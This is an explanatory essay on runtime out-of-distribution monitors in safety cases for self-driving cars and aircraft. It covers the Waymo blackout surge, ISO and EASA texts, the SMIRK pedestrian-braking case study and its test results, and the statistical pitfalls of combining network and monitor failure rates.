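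Each car's decision to ask was cautious and reasonable on its own, but many cars asking at once caused trouble. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty for the company's whole fleet. Suppose, with invented rates, that 800 cars each ask once an hour and each answer takes a minute. About 13 requests arrive per minute, which 70 workers can easily handle. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive per minute and the queue starts to grow. Testing one car at a time would never reveal this problem, even if it measured the false alarm rate accurately.

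CBS News also reports that mobile data service failed and cut the cars off, whereas Waymo blames the volume of requests in its filing. Either way, the same event disturbed the cars' surroundings and weakened their fallback at the same time. Waymo does not describe what triggers a request, so the episode is evidence about fallbacks, not any particular detector.

Waymo has since set up internal alerts for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark junctions without sending a request. Skipping this check removes the queue, but it is safe only if the cars handle those junctions correctly on their own. Experts disagree about how much humans should be involved. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage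 raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer.

Even with better handling of dark signals, the fleet was still unprepared for some emergencies. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

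## What a monitor adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers must get the case approved before deployment and keep it up to date for as long as the system operates. The top claim might be that a car brakes in time for pedestrians on country roads in daylight. Narrower claims about parts of the system support it, and each rests on evidence such as a test result or a design review.

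A runtime monitor enters this argument in four steps:

1. A hazard analysis lists the ways the system could cause harm. For example, the car might drive into a crate because the network labelled it as road.
2. Engineers work out how the perception network contributes to the hazard and set a requirement for it, such as a maximum share of missed obstacles within 50 metres.
3. If the network can't meet the requirement in every condition, they set one for the monitor. It covers how many of the network's errors the monitor must reject, how quickly, and how many false alarms it may raise.
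4. Testers collect evidence that the network and the monitor meet their requirements, using data that played no part in building either.

The monitor is also useful after deployment. A safety case depends on assumptions about the environment, and Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any evidence against those assumptions. If the case assumes fog on 1% of journeys and the monitor logs it on 4%, the developers have to revise the case even if no accident has happened.

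### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The rating determines which risk-reduction techniques they should use. Henriksson reports that for the most serious hazards, about two thirds of the software techniques either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. One of these is fault injection, in which testers corrupt a value in the program and check whether the system copes. A network may have millions of weights, so corrupting one proves little, and nobody could test all the combinations.

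A network that labels a tiger "person" has no fault in this sense, because every calculation ran as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the process as a loop in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Developers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as a low sun, and change the system if the risk is too high. They then test it on the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known group. Finally, they estimate how likely the system is to meet hazardous scenarios that are still unknown, and accept the remaining risk only if it is small enough.

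Engineers can test whether a monitor raises an alarm in a known scenario, such as a dirty lens, but they can only argue that it probably would in an unknown one.

ISO published ISO 21448 in 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in 2024. Henriksson wrote in 2023, when ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation, that neither explains how to evaluate safety measures for deep networks. AMLAS, a method that University of York researchers published in 2021, is more practical. It has six stages: defining the scope of the safety argument, setting requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Developers produce 34 documents over the six stages and complete one part of the argument at the end of each stage.

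The European aviation regulator EASA has set out its expectations in a series of concept papers. Torens and Gupta (2025) summarise certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be supervised during operation and checked against the training distribution. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers must demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), with no critical gaps. The concept papers are guidance, so these requirements are not yet law.

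The binding rules are still in preparation. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It responds to the European Union's AI Act and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered them as of September (AVweb, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which was expected in 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The AI Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through each sector's rules. Its duties for safety components apply from 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

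| Text | Subject | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | hazards from functions that work as designed | published standard, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | published specification, also voluntary |
| AMLAS | safety cases for learned components | advice |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists or cooperates with people | guidance since March 2024 |
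| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | adds advanced automation | draft guidance, released in June |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics | proposed rules, not in force |
| EU AI Act | AI in general | law, with duties for safety components postponed to 2028 |

None of these texts yet legally obliges a developer to fit an out-of-distribution monitor to a car or an aircraft.

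### SMIRK, a safety case in full

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case, following SOTIF and AMLAS, for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its ODD is deliberately narrow: a rural road between green fields, clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

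A radar scans for objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, an autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image inside the detected box, and the monitor rejects the detection if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. A few simple rules then exclude impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes all checks, the car brakes with full force.

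The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a cone or a cube changed the error too little to be detected, so the team gave it only the contents of the box instead. The autoencoder was still so unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres that they turned it off at that range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of close-up training images.

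The hazard analysis identified two failures that can be fatal. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it can brake for something that isn't a pedestrian (ghost braking), which the driver has no chance to counteract. The team therefore required the perception component to find pedestrians and to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. The monitor addresses the second requirement.

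The development images showed three simulated pedestrians and one strange object, a cylinder. For the final verification, engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images of three other pedestrians, a cube and a pyramid. The table compares the results with the team's limits.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of images, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
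| Missed pedestrians as a share of images, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections. The monitor rejected all the cubes and pyramids and brought the total well below it. However, about half of the network's 330 false detections within 80 metres were children it had detected but boxed imprecisely. Borg and colleagues agree that braking for them would have been right, so these cases were not ghost braking.

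The monitor also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The overall miss rate is still within the 7% limit, but the separate results for men, women and children show that 92% of the additional misses involved one figure, a male road worker. Road workers belong to SMIRK's ODD, but the development images contained none, so the monitor often flagged him as an anomaly. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of the images within 50 metres. SMIRK was also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

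The test limit in the last row of the table is looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, so 1% may fail, but the test allowed 3%. The network alone meets both limits, but with the monitor it meets only the 3% limit and so fails the written requirement.

This monitor runs only after the network has found a pedestrian, so it can prevent braking but never cause it, and it can't help when the network misses someone. SMIRK also ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once the monitor has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection can keep the car from braking for a person at all. This risk is acceptable in the safety case because a human driver remains in charge. In a car without a driver, nobody could correct a missed pedestrian, and the same monitor might do more harm than good. EASA warns more generally that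 placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a clear role, training and a workable way to take over.

The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. In the 25 main scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking as soon as the radar predicted a collision within four seconds. It avoided a collision in all but two of them, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. It never braked for a shape in 26 other drives, made up of 13 planned scenarios and 13 repeats with slightly altered values. Even if those 26 drives were a random sample of real encounters with strange objects, they would show with 95% confidence only that ghost braking occurs in less than about 11% of such encounters.

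Scripts place every object in the simulator, so the test shapes were not a random sample. The background barely changes apart from moving clouds. All the shapes share one simple radar signature, so the tests can't show how the radar would respond to real objects. AMLAS requires evidence that the test platform represents the one used in operation. SMIRK meets this requirement easily because it operates in the simulator where it was tested, but a version for real roads would need new evidence. Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they leave open how engineers should specify examples of non-pedestrians in simulated data.

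### Evidence for conditions nobody foresaw

SMIRK's testers used cubes and pyramids as unfamiliar objects because the simulator's catalogue contained them. On a real road, the object might be a mattress or an escaped animal. Engineers can measure a monitor's detection rate only on conditions they have examples of, and the rate could be much lower on the unforeseen conditions the monitor is meant to detect.

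Testing on different objects from those used in development, as the SMIRK team did, is better than testing on the same ones because it shows whether the monitor handles something new. But people chose both sets from the same catalogue, and a cube may resemble a cylinder far more than a mattress does. Cheng and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the field had no rigorous method for designing and validating out-of-distribution detectors. They gave their own demonstration as an example of poor practice because its only unfamiliar inputs for a digit classifier were pictures of clothes.

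Developers can limit the harm from surprises by starting with a few vehicles, low speeds or a safety driver, and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. After T hours without a dangerous error, the error rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence, provided that errors occur independently at a constant rate. For example, if 100 cars each drive 3,000 hours in a year without a dangerous error, the upper bound is about one error per 100,000 hours. If the company then runs 10,000 cars for the same number of hours each, up to about 300 dangerous errors a year would still be consistent with that bound.

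The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a year of driving in a desert city provides no evidence about driving in snow. Rare events that affect many cars at once are especially hard to find this way. Waymo already had more than 800 cars driving in the affected part of San Francisco on the day the 2025 blackout caused a surge of requests to its remote workers.

Recordings from vehicles in use can supply unforeseen cases, and EASA suggests that regulators ask how developers will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. But if the system saves only the frames that the monitor rejects, engineers never see the unfamiliar frames it accepts, so they also have to check a random sample of accepted frames. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor misses a fifth of those, a reviewer has to look through about 50,000 frames to find one miss. Comparing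 the camera with a radar or laser scanner can narrow the search, but only for errors that the other sensor reveals. Field data also can't help the first vehicle that encounters a new condition.

Several different monitors might cover more unforeseen conditions than one, since a condition that escapes one may trigger another, but developers have to show that this happens. Dario and colleagues use separate monitors for operation outside the ODD, unfamiliar inputs inside it, and inputs on which the particular network fails. Cheng and colleagues add checks that compare sensors, apply physical laws or look for contradictions between successive frames. On runway images, the three monitors together caught slightly fewer errors than they would have if each had caught errors independently of the others. Adding monitors also increases the number of false alarms.

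Narrowing the ODD is the most dependable remedy where the system can measure the conditions, because a rule about speed or daylight works without any examples of what lies outside it. However, it makes the system less useful, and even a narrow ODD is hard to test completely. The SMIRK team's pedestrian scenarios had 2,430 possible combinations, from which the team chose 25 so that every pair of values occurred at least once. These tests could miss a failure that needs three particular values together. Objects excluded by the ODD can also still appear on the road. SMIRK's ODD allows no object except a pedestrian, but the team rightly tested other shapes for this reason.

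None of this evidence covers deliberate attacks, since people who alter an input on purpose can defeat detectors that work well on accidental changes.

### Why engineers can't simply multiply failure rates

Suppose the network is wrong on one frame in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 1,000 in its own tests. It is tempting to conclude that only one frame in a million contains an error that gets through. The correct formula is

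P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong)

where the last term is the share of the network's actual errors that the monitor accepts. A miss rate from other tests can replace it only if the monitor does equally well on the errors the network really makes. That is often doubtful, because the network and the monitor usually share a camera and training images, and a feature monitor also uses the network's own features.

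In this invented example, testers measure the monitor's average miss rate by inserting the same number of artificial errors per thousand frames in clear weather and in fog:

| | Clear weather | Fog | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Network wrong | 0.1% | 50% | 0.599% |
| Monitor misses an inserted error | 1% | 60% | 1.59% |
| Real errors accepted | about 10 | 3,000 | about 3,010 |

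Multiplying the two averages, 0.599% and 1.59%, predicts about 95 accepted errors in a million frames. If the monitor misses real errors at the same rates as inserted ones in each kind of weather, the true number is about 3,010, more than 30 times as many. The product is too low because most of the network's real errors are in fog, where the monitor works badly, but its average miss rate comes mostly from errors inserted in clear weather, where it works well.

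The runway monitors show that a monitor can miss either a larger or a smaller share of errors when the network fails more often. Under severe noise, the network failed far more often than on ordinary images. The feature monitor caught a smaller share of these errors, while the input monitor caught all of them by rejecting every image. Multiplying the network's average failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate would therefore have underestimated the rate of undetected errors for the feature monitor and overestimated it for the input monitor.

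Measuring how many of the network's errors a monitor accepts takes a lot of data. Suppose a safety case allows one accepted error in ten million frames and the network is wrong on one frame in 1,000. The monitor may then accept at most one in 10,000 of the network's errors. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor must reject all of about 30,000 independent network errors. Finding that many errors takes about 30 million labelled frames, and the result holds only for the mix of weather and roads in those frames. A team that can't collect this evidence has to claim less for the monitor and make up the difference with a better network, an independent sensor or a narrower operational design domain.
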